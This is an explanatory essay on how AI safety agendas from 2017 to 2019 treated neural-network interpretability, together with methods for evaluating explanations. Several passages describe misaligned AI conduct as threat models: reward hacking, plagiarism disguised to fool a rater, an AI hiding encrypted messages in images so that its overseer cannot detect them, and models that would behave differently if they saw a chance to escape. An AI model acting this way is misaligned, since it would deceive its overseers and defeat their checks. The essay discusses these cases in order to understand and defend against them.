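# Transparency and Interpretability as an Open Safety Problem, 2017 to 2019

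## What does it mean to say that a neural network is opaque?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers, called weights, that no programmer chose. A training process adjusts the weights in small steps until the program does well on a set of examples. People know how the network learned because they designed that process, but this does not tell them what it learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) begins its survey of the field with this distinction.

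A neural network is opaque in the sense that its owner can print every weight and record every intermediate number between input and output, and still be unable to say how the network reached its answer or what it would do with an input unlike the ones tried so far. Interpretability is the study of what a trained model computes internally, in terms a person can understand. Between 2017 and 2019, people working on AI safety (the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm) treated interpretability as an unsolved problem. In the same years, a small group at Google Brain, a research division of Google, and then at OpenAI began to analyze one image classifier unit by unit.

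### A network with eight weights

A simple input to a neural network is an image of three pixels in a row, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A neuron multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds the products, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. The resulting number is the neuron's activation for that input. (Real neurons usually also add a constant to the sum, which can be ignored here.)

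Let the first layer have two neurons, A with the weights 1, 0 and −1, and B with the weights −1, 0 and 1. The second layer has one neuron, C, which takes the activations of A and B as inputs, with a weight of 1 on each.

| Brightness (left, middle, right) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C is active whenever the two ends of the strip differ, whichever end is brighter, so it works as a crude edge detector. But C's weights are both 1, and they would be the same if A responded to whiskers and B to wheels. Chris Olah, a central figure in the Google Brain and OpenAI work, later argued more generally in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) that a weight is meaningful to us only once we understand the activations it connects.

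Sometimes a useful quantity is spread across several neurons. Subtracting B from A gives the signed difference in brightness, which neither neuron represents alone: 0.8 for the top strip in the table and −0.8 for its mirror image. A weighted combination of a layer's neurons is called a direction, because the layer's activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space and the weights as a vector in that space. A feature is a property of the input that a neuron or a direction responds to, such as "brighter on the left".

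Anyone can work all this out on paper for a network with eight weights. For a large network, *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares the job to reverse engineering a big compiled program, with the weights as the machine instructions. It adds that neuroscientists might greatly value the access to connection strengths that researchers already have in artificial networks. Researchers can look at every weight and activation, but it is difficult to find out what the values represent.

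### InceptionV1

Most of the detailed work of the period concerned a single network, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) built it for the ImageNet challenge and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions*. In this contest, programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. InceptionV1 won in 2014. The top five guesses from seven copies combined did not include the right category for 6.67% of the images. For a single copy run once on each image, the figure was 10.07%.

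The network has 22 layers with weights, and the designers' figures add up to about 6.8 million weights. It is convolutional, so it applies the same neuron, with the same weights, at every position in the image. A neuron taken over all its positions is a channel, though many authors also call this a "neuron" or "unit". *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes a layer's activations as a cube, with position along two sides and channel along the third. In layer mixed3a the cube is 28 by 28 by 256, so one photograph produces 200,704 activations in that layer alone.

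The layer names come up constantly in this literature. The network begins with three ordinary convolutional layers (conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2). Nine larger blocks follow (mixed3a and mixed3b, mixed4a through mixed4e, and mixed5a and mixed5b), each of which runs convolutions of several sizes in parallel. A number after the layer name identifies a channel, so "mixed4a, unit 11" is one particular detector. The nine blocks output 5,488 channels in total. According to Distill, the online journal that published most of the work, the whole network has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to go through one by one.

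*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses InceptionV1 because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, though the authors did not yet know why. Starting with such a network was sensible for a new science, but it made the best-studied example a favourable one. Success at reading InceptionV1 is therefore weaker evidence about networks in general than success with a randomly chosen network would be. InceptionV1 also only labels photographs, so it is very different from the systems that safety researchers worried about.

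### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Someone who asks why a network gave a certain answer might want to know which part of the input mattered, what some unit inside the network responds to, or what algorithm the weights carry out. Even the three-pixel network shows how different these questions are.

Attribution deals with the parts of one particular input. A simple method multiplies each pixel by the rate at which the output would change if that pixel got slightly brighter. For the strip 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and the neuron C, the scores are 0.9 for the left pixel, 0 for the middle and −0.1 for the right. A saliency map displays such scores over an image as a heatmap. If the strip is flipped, the right pixel scores 0.9 and the left one −0.1. Each map is correct about its own image, but a person who saw only one of them would get the wrong idea of what C does. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*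 also argues that single pixels are a poor unit of explanation in real photographs because the meaning of each depends heavily on the others. It instead examines whether a floppy ear, detected at some position by a hidden layer (one between input and output), contributed to the label "Labrador retriever".

Researchers use feature visualization to study a unit itself rather than its response to a particular image. They search for an input that makes the unit as active as possible, then inspect that input. For neuron A, the search ends with a white pixel on the left and a black one on the right. For neuron C, it can end with white on either the left or the right, depending on where it started, so someone who ran it only once might well mistake C for a copy of A.

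Researchers who study circuits look for the algorithm a network computes. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. In this case, C computes the size of the difference between the left and right pixels, and it does so for every possible strip, including those nobody has tried. This generality is Olah's reason for studying weights. A photograph classifier has far too many possible inputs for anyone to learn its behaviour by sampling, and saliency maps describe its behaviour only near one input at a time. The weights are a finite description of what the network does on all inputs, but using that description depends on being able to read them, which is difficult.

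The literature conflated these questions. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) warned readers that some earlier papers had used "feature visualization" to mean attribution. In computer vision, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency maps.

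### The tools before 2017

Researchers already had several tools for attribution and for studying units. *Feature Visualization* credits Dumitru Erhan and colleagues with introducing activation maximization, the usual name for optimizing an input to excite a chosen neuron, in 2009. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, presented saliency maps for individual photographs and artificial images that represented a whole class. The same year Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, showed what excited the channels of a classifier, and covered parts of a photograph to see which ones the classification depended on. They wrote that there was still little insight into how such models worked inside. DeepDream, which Google released in 2015, altered an image to strengthen the response of a whole layer. Its pictures started a small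 art movement, and Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), writing on Google's research blog, describe their later work on individual neurons as a continuation of DeepDream. LIME, from 2016, perturbs an input many times and measures how the prediction changes, without examining the model's internals.

Researchers lacked a way to read the weights. They often displayed those of the first layer, which connect directly to pixels and pixels need no interpreting, but they rarely looked at the weights of later layers. Voss and colleagues believed that nobody before the circuits project had mapped the weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) date their own first attempts to 2018. The ambition was older, and Barez and colleagues point to work from the 1990s that extracted the internal mechanisms of recurrent networks, which process sequences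 step by step, as simple state machines.

### Transparency, interpretability, explainability

Researchers at the time did not agree on terminology. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which covers whatever else one can learn from a trained model without exposing its mechanism. Saliency maps are post-hoc explanations, as are the reasons people give for their own decisions. Lipton observed that humans are not transparent in any of the senses he listed.

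The strictest of those senses is simulatability, which means that a person could take the input and the weights and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. InceptionV1 needs about 1.5 billion multiplications and additions for one photograph. At one per second without a break, that would take more than 47 years, and the person would then have the label but probably no better idea of why the network produced it. Lipton's weaker sense, decomposability, requires only that each part of the model have an intuitive explanation, which is much closer to what the circuits researchers wanted. He does not treat opacity as peculiar to neural networks, since a long enough list of rules could be less transparent than a compact network.

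Other papers distinguished the terms differently or not at all. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain, or present in understandable terms, to a human, and noted little consensus on what it was or how to measure it. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) found that authors often used all three words as synonyms. Usage has since settled somewhat. In 10 of the 15 interviews in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), people from industry and academia took interpretability to mean understanding the model's inner workings, with explainability as the broader word. Safety agendas from 2017 to 2019 often used "transparency" where a researcher today would use "interpretability".

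In policy debates, transparency usually means that companies disclose what data they trained on, what tests they ran, and what went wrong. Disclosure may be valuable, but it doesn't make the model itself less opaque. A company could publish every weight of a model without knowing how the model works. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats access, open code and documentation as independent of mechanistic understanding.

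### Two reasons a safeguard can be missing

Suppose a patient in 1920 dies of a blood infection after surgery. If the surgeon had not washed his hands, the hospital failed to use a precaution that everyone knew about. Rules, money or a stricter head of surgery could have closed this adoption gap. But doctors also had no antibiotic to treat the infection once it had taken hold, because nobody knew how to make one. That was a knowledge gap, and no rule could have closed it.

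The distinction matters for machine learning because a demand for explanations can be met without making a network less opaque. In 2016 observers expected new European Union rules to give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions that affected them. Lipton pointed out that nobody had settled what form such an explanation should take, or how to prove it was correct and not merely reassuring. A law can require a bank to provide a saliency map, which closes an adoption gap if the bank has been neglecting to produce one. Researchers would still need to determine whether the map gives the real reason for the decision.

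Barez and colleagues define an "interpretability gap" as the disparity between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it. The gap can widen even during years of real progress in interpretability if the models improve faster.

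## How did the safety agendas describe the problem?

Research agendas largely list problems that researchers do not know how to solve, so the AI safety agendas from 2016 to 2018 are good evidence of whether people at the time saw the opacity of neural networks as a knowledge gap. Nearly all of them mention it, but most discuss it only briefly, and those that went further differed on what exactly was missing.

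### One line in *Concrete Problems*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) set out five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker (a side effect), or disable its own vision so it finds no mess (reward hacking). It should treat a stray sweet wrapper differently from a stray phone, even though people can't check every decision (scalable oversight). It should not experiment with putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

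"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists transparency near the end among related topics, alongside privacy, fairness, security, abuse and policy, rather than as one of its five main problems. The entry consists of the question "How can we understand what complicated ML systems are doing?" and four citations. Chris Olah, one of the paper's two lead authors, wrote or co-wrote two of the cited works, so the entry's brevity was not due to ignorance of the subject.

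"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not explain why it left interpretability off its list of problems, but its organization suggests a reason. The paper sorts problems by whether the design fault lies in the objective, the difficulty of checking the objective, or the learning process. Opacity fits none of these categories. An unreadable network does not cause a robot to break a vase, although a readable one might have warned somebody beforehand. Amodei and colleagues called research on neighbouring topics urgent and promising, but a student choosing a problem from the paper's list would not have started with interpretability.

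The safety agendas did discuss "goal transparency" as a way to limit side effects. Designers would treat an agent's actions as a code for its goal and train the agent so that an observer could decode them. Actions that caused a lot of disruption unrelated to the goal would be harder to decode, so the training would discourage them. This would make the agent's behavior easier to interpret without anyone looking inside its network.

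The grant-maker Open Philanthropy had similar priorities. In May 2016 its head, Karnofsky, worried in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that harmful behaviour might be hard to distinguish from behaviour that was merely clever. The piece mentions transparency and "understandability" only in a parenthesis, as aspects of making machine learning reliable and usable, though Karnofsky's worry sounds like an argument for interpretability. A note added in June refers readers to *Concrete Problems* for more on the technical challenges. A year later the organization's programme officer for AI risk, Dewey (2017), named reward learning and reliability as two priority areas for technical research in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. Reward learning meant getting a system to learn what people want by interacting with them. Dewey described reliability as making sure that systems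 do not behave very differently in new situations than they did in training. Neither description mentions examining a model's internals.

### Why a cleverer overseer is not enough

A 2016 agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of very capable AI, goes into more detail. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, covers eight research areas and discusses transparency under one of them, informed oversight. The aim of informed oversight is to train a system to act in ways that help an overseer judge its performance accurately.

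The problem arises from a proposal by Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. The designers of an AI system would have a person rate its actions and would train it to earn high ratings, instead of writing down a goal for it. This works only if the person can tell good actions from bad ones, and Taylor and colleagues give two examples of how someone smarter than the system could still fail to do so.

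Suppose people train a system to write novels, using a library of human novels as examples, and a reader scores each result. Even if the system is much less intelligent than the reader, it can copy a book from the library and reword it by some simple scheme so that a text search finds no match. A reader with both books open would easily see the copying, but they would first have to know which book to open. In a library of 100,000 novels, they might have to check every one. The reader's intelligence helps much less than one might expect, because copying a book takes much less work than detecting the copy. A reworded classic would presumably score well, so training would reinforce the plagiarism.

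The cat-picture example is more extreme, and Taylor and colleagues concede that it is less plausible. System A draws cats, and system B has to make sure that A isn't using the pictures to pass messages to a third system, C. Computers commonly store a pixel's brightness as an eight-digit binary number between 0 and 255. Changing the last digit turns 200 (11001000) into 201 (11001001), which no viewer would notice. Taylor and colleagues assume that in an honest picture these last digits are random. A greyscale picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million such digits, enough for about 125,000 characters of text.

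If A wrote plain text there, B could read it. But A can first encrypt the text with C's public key, which anyone can use. Only C, who holds the matching private key, can then decrypt it. To everyone else, suitably encrypted text looks like random digits. So B sees what look like random digits whether or not A is honest, and has no effective way to tell which is the case, even if B is more intelligent than A.

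MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the written version of a talk, restated the argument in February 2017 in terms of computing time. Embedding a secret message might take polynomial time, while detecting it might take exponential time. Roughly, doubling the length of the message multiplies the work of hiding it by a fixed factor, while each additional digit could double the work of finding it. The talk also gave a more serious example, noting that the "story" could just as well be a plan for curing cancer.

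The novel and the cat pictures both illustrate why an overseer shouldn't judge a system by its output alone. A computation inside A encrypts the message, and an overseer who could read that computation would not need to decode the picture. Taylor and colleagues bring in transparency because it could let an overseer evaluate a system's internal reasons for a decision instead of the decision in isolation. The examples show that an overseer may have no alternative to reading those internal reasons, but not that anyone can read them.

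### What MIRI thought was missing

Taylor and colleagues knew of many existing methods, including visualizations of what networks represent and black-box methods such as LIME. They called the visualization techniques preliminary and thought it unclear whether black-box methods would scale to highly capable systems. Other researchers avoided the difficulty of interpreting complex models by using models simple enough to read, such as short lists of rules for medical predictions.

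Their main complaint was that none of this work addressed a system that might manipulate its supervisors or get around their checks. They added that researchers did not even understand what sort of formal or statistical guarantee they would want before trusting their own assessment of such a system.

They sketch a solution, also suggested by Christiano, in which the system produces a report alongside each action to help the overseer evaluate it, so nobody has to read the network. For a novel, the report could list the books the story copies or refers to. But if disclosing plagiarism lowers the score, training will discourage disclosure, so the designers would also have to reward the system for being informative when the information counts against it. Nobody knew what form the report should take in general. A list of books might expose plagiarism but not a hidden message, and the designers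 could not tailor a report to an offence they hadn't thought of. The 2017 talk includes the same proposal but leaves out the review of methods for inspecting networks.

Elsewhere, the MIRI agenda passes over what looks like an obvious use for interpretability. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable about an army that built a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well, and it turned out to be judging brightness, because every Soviet tank in the training pictures stood in sunshine and every American one under cloud. Machine learning researcher Tom Dietterich told them about a similar case in his own laboratory, where a classifier had learned to recognize insects on microscope slides by the size of the bubbles. Someone able to interpret either system could have found the fault directly. But Taylor and colleagues treat the tank story as a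 problem of ambiguous training data, and propose classifiers that flag a case for a human whenever several rules fit the examples equally well. This might well be the better fix, since it doesn't require anyone to inspect the network. It also shows how easily people who cared about opaque failures could look for solutions other than interpretability.

### A duty to explain, but no method

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* came out of a conference in January 2017. They set out norms rather than a research plan, and about 1,200 AI and robotics researchers have signed them. Two of the 23 principles concern explanation. "Failure transparency" means that if an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why. "Judicial transparency" means that an autonomous system involved in a judicial decision should provide a satisfactory explanation that a competent human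 authority can audit.

Neither principle mentions the possibility that nobody can do this. The safety principle says systems should be verifiably safe "where applicable and feasible", but the failure transparency principle has no such qualification. The research funding principle lists several thorny questions about robustness, prosperity, law and values, but none about understanding what networks compute. Taken literally, failure transparency would rule out much of deep learning wherever it could hurt someone. More likely, the signatories expected that an adequate explanation would somehow be available when people needed it.

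Failure transparency is also a weaker demand than transparency before release, because it applies after the harm. Investigators of an accident can concentrate on what the network did with the input that led to it, while someone who checks a system before release doesn't know which of its countless possible inputs to worry about.

Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, called the two principles "much too narrow" and refused to sign. Hibbard wanted developers to tell the public the purpose and means of every advanced AI system, and cited the Volkswagen emissions scandal as evidence that reputable companies hide misconduct in secret software. Publishing Volkswagen's software would have exposed the cheating because somebody had programmed it to cheat. Disclosing a neural network would not have the same effect, so Hibbard's proposal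 would close an adoption gap but not the knowledge gap.

### Looking for failures before they happen

In February 2018 Christiano, by then at OpenAI, described a much more specific use for transparency. He was concerned with worst-case performance, which meant making sure that a powerful system never fails catastrophically, even on rare or unfamiliar inputs. Good average performance is not enough if one failure can do irreversible damage. He was more interested in malign failures, where a model applies its intelligence to something harmful, than in benign ones, where it is simply incompetent. He discussed three approaches and thought all of them very difficult.

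One approach is adversarial training, in which a second system searches for inputs that cause a catastrophe and the designers train the model on whatever it finds. To illustrate the limitation, Christiano supposed that the Nth failure takes 2<sup>N</sup> seconds to find, so the 24th would take about 194 days and the 35th more than a thousand years. The real world is far more complex than any training procedure, so it will produce failures that the search never found. Another approach is verification, or proving mathematically that no input leads to bad behaviour. This is hard for large models, and it needs a precise definition of bad behaviour, which people generally don't have for the cases they most care about.

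The alternative is to look inside the model. Christiano illustrated this with a thought experiment in which aliens simulate human evolution to produce mathematicians. The aliens take some humans out of the simulation and give them problems, which the humans always solve. If the aliens can only test behaviour, they may conclude that these humans are reliable, but looking inside the humans' heads might show that they work on the problems only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

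Christiano also gave a reason to think such an inspection could be feasible, at least for malign failures. Malign failures require intelligence, and training improves a part of the model only through what that part does on the training examples, so a part that never does anything on them can't become intelligent. Any machinery that would produce a malign failure must therefore already be running during training, in conditions where it happens to behave well. An inspector could study the model's activity on actual training data instead of analyzing the model in the abstract. Christiano warned that the argument was extremely subtle and easy to get wrong. The argument is much less useful for benign failures, such as sorting tanks by the weather.

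Christiano saw two serious obstacles. One was that deeply understanding what a model is thinking probably requires being smarter than the model, which will be a problem once models are smarter than people. He hoped to get around this with amplification, his term for strengthening a human overseer with the help of AI systems. If the overseer could stay ahead of the model, the existing research, on models whose tasks are within human abilities, might remain relevant.

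The other obstacle arises when designers use the tools to fix a model. If an inspection reveals a way the model could fail catastrophically, the designers might generate suitable examples and train the failure away. Doing this repeatedly may eliminate the failures their tools can detect and leave the ones people can't comprehend. Selection alone could cause this, without any model intending to deceive. Christiano advised anyone less than confident in their tools to treat such a discovery as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

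In the discussion that followed, one critic objected that transparency could add some safety but could not guarantee it, because nobody could show that the tools would reveal every failure mode in a form people understood. This seems correct, and Christiano's argument about training data doesn't answer it, because that argument covers where an inspector should look, not whether they will recognize what they find. Even so, Christiano attached more importance to the matter than anyone else discussed so far. He thought that if nobody could solve the worst-case problem, it would be doubtful whether aligned machine learning was feasible at all. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* starts from the same worry, that a model may perform well in training but behave unacceptably on some later input. The agenda was developed at OpenAI with Christiano as a mentor.

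### How the agendas looked side by side in 2018

In May 2018, Everitt, Lea and Hutter surveyed work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence across a wide variety of tasks, in *AGI Safety Literature Review*. They listed the problems in nine agendas or research programmes, three of which they inferred from a group's recent publications, and identified seven recurring clusters. One cluster is "intelligibility", or how to build agents whose decisions people can understand.

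The review is weak evidence that the field had agreed on transparency as a core problem. It connects only two items to the cluster, MIRI's informed oversight and "explainable decisions". The second comes from a UC Berkeley agenda whose connection to AGI, the reviewers remark, had "all but vanished". They say that DeepMind was also working on intelligibility, but it isn't among the eight problems in their entry for DeepMind. Their entry for *Concrete Problems* lists the five main problems and omits the line on transparency.

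The review's one paragraph on progress calls it "infamously hard" to understand exactly what a deep network has learned, then gives some encouraging examples, including *Feature Visualization* and a study that used plots of a network's activations to explore how it played Atari games. Its examples also include Psychlab, a simulated 3D environment in which DeepMind researchers gave agents tests from psychology. Those tests led to a simple improvement in one agent, but they measure behaviour and don't reveal the computation behind it.

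### DeepMind's optimism

DeepMind began a safety blog in 2018. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* announced its first post, in which Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini divided technical safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification means defining what a system should do, robustness means keeping it safe when conditions change, and assurance means monitoring and controlling it in operation. They put interpretability under assurance. Rudner and Toner later used the same categories in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* and introduced interpretability as a means to assurance, a way for people to check whether somebody else's solution has worked.

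That November, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed a way of aligning AI agents with their users' intentions. People would give feedback to train a reward model, which learns what the user wants, and this model would supply the rewards for training an agent. They also discuss five sources of confidence that the method has worked: design choices, testing, interpretability, formal verification and theoretical guarantees.

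They write that deep networks are "mostly black boxes" and that people consider their internal workings very difficult to understand. But they see "reason for optimism" that researchers will make these networks increasingly transparent. Their examples, which they call preliminary, include studies of what agents attend to when making decisions, measurements of how strongly a model's output depends on a human concept, translations of activations into ordinary language, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. They are more pessimistic about theory, and describe a "dire lack" of theoretical guarantees for deep learning. On formal verification, they report that researchers have handled networks with over a million parameters, which is impressive progress but still well short of a network the size of InceptionV1.

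The most ambitious idea in their discussion of trust is the safety certificate, which is evidence that would persuade a third party to trust a system. Developers could use certificates to show that they had acted responsibly or complied with regulations, and perhaps to make competition between them less dangerous. A certificate might be a score on an outsider's secret set of tests, a formal proof that a computer can check, or "evidence of interpretability properties". The third option is much vaguer than the first two. The definition of interpretability they borrow from Doshi-Velez and Kim does not make clear what an interpretability property is, or why one should convince a sceptical regulator.

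Leike and colleagues also proposed a way to reduce how much people would need to interpret. Because the reward model is separate from the agent, someone who understood the reward model would know what the agent was trying to achieve, even without understanding how it chose its actions. They expected the reward model to be easier to interpret than the agent, provided that judging an outcome is easier than producing it. The idea is sensible, but the evidence they had at the time was behavioural. Researchers had compared the learned rewards with the game's real score in nine Atari games. The two matched well in some games, such as Beamrider, and poorly in others, such as Breakout. This comparison requires a true score, and Leike and colleagues proposed reward modeling for tasks that have none.

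### Was transparency a central open problem?

The claim that nobody knows how to make networks transparent can mean that no method exists, that existing methods don't scale, or that a model could fool those methods. These three claims have different consequences, and the agendas support them to different degrees.

Almost no one claimed that there was no method. *Concrete Problems* has only a single line on the subject, but even that line cites existing work. Taylor and colleagues came closest to making the claim, but only about the narrower task of overseeing a highly capable system that might manipulate its overseers. They had neither a method for this task nor a clear idea of what would count as success.

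A more common view was that methods existed but did not yet go far enough. Leike and colleagues, who were hopeful, and Everitt and colleagues, who offered no forecast, roughly held this view. Taylor and colleagues had doubts about scaling black-box methods in particular. Christiano thought the difficulty came less from a model's size than from its intelligence relative to the person inspecting it.

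Only Taylor and colleagues and Christiano clearly raised the possibility that oversight or transparency tools could be fooled. Leike and colleagues came close when they said that a reward model trained to express itself in natural language should do so without producing rationalizations, but they didn't pursue the point when discussing interpretability. The possibility matters because ordinary progress in interpretability may not address it. A tool could give excellent explanations of an image classifier and still fail on a model that developers had repeatedly trained against that tool. Researchers could reasonably keep improving their existing methods if scale were the only problem, but if models can also come to evade those methods, researchers need evidence from cases where something is working against the methods.

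The safety agendas did not treat transparency as a central open problem. Amodei and colleagues put it outside their main list, and Dewey did not name it as a priority. The Asilomar signatories demanded its benefits without discussing how to achieve them. Christiano, and later Leike and colleagues, gave it a specific function, but always alongside other approaches that might do the same job. Where these writers discussed transparency as a technical matter, they treated it as something for researchers to work out, and none of them described a finished safeguard that developers were neglecting to use.

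| Agenda | Place of transparency | What was unsolved | Proposed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | One line in a list of related topics | How to understand what complicated systems are doing | None specified |
| Karnofsky, 2016 | A parenthesis under reliability and usability | Not specified | Reducing the risk of accidents |
| Taylor and colleagues, 2016 | Part of one research area out of eight | How to oversee a capable system that may manipulate people, and what guarantee to ask for | Judging a system's reasons as well as its decisions |
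| Future of Life Institute, 2017 | Two principles out of 23 | No technical problem acknowledged | Explaining harm after the fact and auditing judicial decisions |
| Christiano, 2018 | One of three approaches to worst-case performance | How to understand models smarter than people, and how to avoid selecting for failures the tools miss | Finding malign failures before they occur |
| Everitt and colleagues, 2018 | One cluster of problems out of seven | What exactly a deep network has learned | Understanding agents' decisions |
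| Leike and colleagues, 2018 | One of five ways to establish trust | How networks that are mostly black boxes work internally | Evidence for a safety certificate |

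## How could anyone tell whether an explanation was right?

Leike and colleagues suggested safety certificates based on interpretability, but a regulator who received one would need a way to check the explanation in it. Anyone can check a prediction against the true answer, but there is no independent record of why a network made that prediction. So besides lacking methods for explaining networks, researchers had no agreed test of whether a method had worked.

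### A word with several meanings

Lipton complained in 2016 that papers kept calling models interpretable without saying what this meant, which gave the claims a "quasi-scientific" character. Among the possible meanings, Lipton listed simulatability and decomposability, which apply to a finished model, and algorithmic transparency, which applies to the training process. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, will arrive at a single solution, but they have no such proof for deep networks. However, a linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, so whether linear models are "more interpretable" than neural networks depends on which meaning is used.

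A model's weights can mislead even when they look easy to interpret. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

Lipton thought people demand interpretability when a model's test score leaves out something they care about. One such model predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. In the hospital records, these patients did die less often, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would get less of it, and measuring the model's accuracy on past records would not reveal this problem.

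An explanation might expose this mistake or hide it. Lipton warned that explanations optimized to satisfy people can be plausible but misleading, much as admissions officers have cited "leadership" to disguise discrimination. Anyone offering a post-hoc explanation should therefore state its purpose and show evidence that it serves that purpose.

### Three levels of evidence

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a way to organize that evidence. They wrote that most existing evaluation relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and they distinguished three levels of evaluation. The pneumonia model can illustrate all three. Suppose somebody has explained the model with a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in "high risk" or "low risk".

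In an application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task. Doctors assess patients with and without the tree, and researchers count how many of the model's mistakes the doctors catch, including the ones about asthma. The researchers should also measure how much an explanation written by another doctor helps. This kind of evaluation is slow and expensive, but it directly tests what the hospital cares about.

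In a human-grounded evaluation, ordinary people do a simpler task. They might look at the tree and an invented patient, then guess what the model will predict. Or researchers might tell them the model rated the patient low risk and ask what would have to change for the rating to be high. Researchers later ran tests of this general kind on feature visualizations.

In a functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers use a measurable proxy instead of testing explanations with people. For example, they might count the questions in each decision tree and prefer the tree with fewer. This makes sense only if someone has already shown that shorter trees help people.

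These levels can give conflicting results. A four-question tree that never mentions asthma would do well on length, and laypeople using it might predict the model's output correctly for most patients, but doctors would learn nothing about the model's most dangerous mistake. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed which proxies suit which real tasks as an open question. They also wanted the evaluation to match the claim, so that nobody would present a short tree as evidence of better medical care.

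### Scrambling the network

Some popular explanations failed a much more basic test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used the fact that everything a network has learned is in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers erases it. If a saliency map really shows why the network called a photograph a bird, the map should change a lot after the weights are replaced. A map that barely changes never depended on what the network had learned, so it can't help anyone find faults in that network.

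They ran this test on Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1, and on smaller networks that classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. They randomized Inception v3 block by block in 17 stages, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original by eye and with four numerical measures of similarity.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM clearly failed. Guided Backpropagation traces the output back through the network to the pixels, discarding negative values, and its maps barely changed even when the whole network was random. Guided GradCAM multiplies such a map by a coarser one from the last convolutional layer. The plain gradient (how much the output would change if a pixel got slightly brighter) passed, as did GradCAM, which is the coarser map on its own. GradCAM's result depends somewhat on the similarity measure, because on one of the four its maps stayed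 about as similar to the originals as those of the failed methods.

Two other methods, integrated gradients and multiplying each pixel by its gradient, gave mixed results. The signs of their scores became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a viewer could still make out the bird after several more blocks had been randomized. The multiplication helps explain why the bird stayed visible. A black pixel has brightness 0, so its score is 0 whatever the weights are. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background therefore stays blank and the digit stands out, even if the network is random.

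In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. They trained networks to over 95% accuracy on these labels, which is possible only by memorizing them, and the networks did no better than chance on new pictures. A map that looks the same for one of these networks and for a network trained on the correct labels can't explain how pictures relate to their labels. Guided Backpropagation's maps changed visibly in this test but still marked most of the digit as relevant. The maps from the plain gradient and GradCAM changed substantially.

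The most damaging comparison was with an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network or training data, but its output looked very much like some of the saliency maps. People who see a bird's outline readily accept it as the reason for the label "bird".

The test is much better at rejecting methods than at approving them. A program that converted the weights into a pattern of meaningless dots would pass, because the dots would change whenever the weights did. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also found that the results depend on the images. Its experiments used pictures of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, where only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed. One plausible explanation is that in a photograph of a single bird, a good map and an edge map both have to show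 the bird. This weakens the original evidence against Guided Backpropagation, but the 2021 paper also acknowledges that in general nobody knows what the correct map is.

### Do people do better with a model they can read?

The randomization tests involve no human judgement of whether an explanation helps. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether explanations help people. They ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a model. Within each experiment, everyone who had a model saw the same facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. Some people also saw the model's formula, while for others the model was a black box. In most of the experiments, the model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight.

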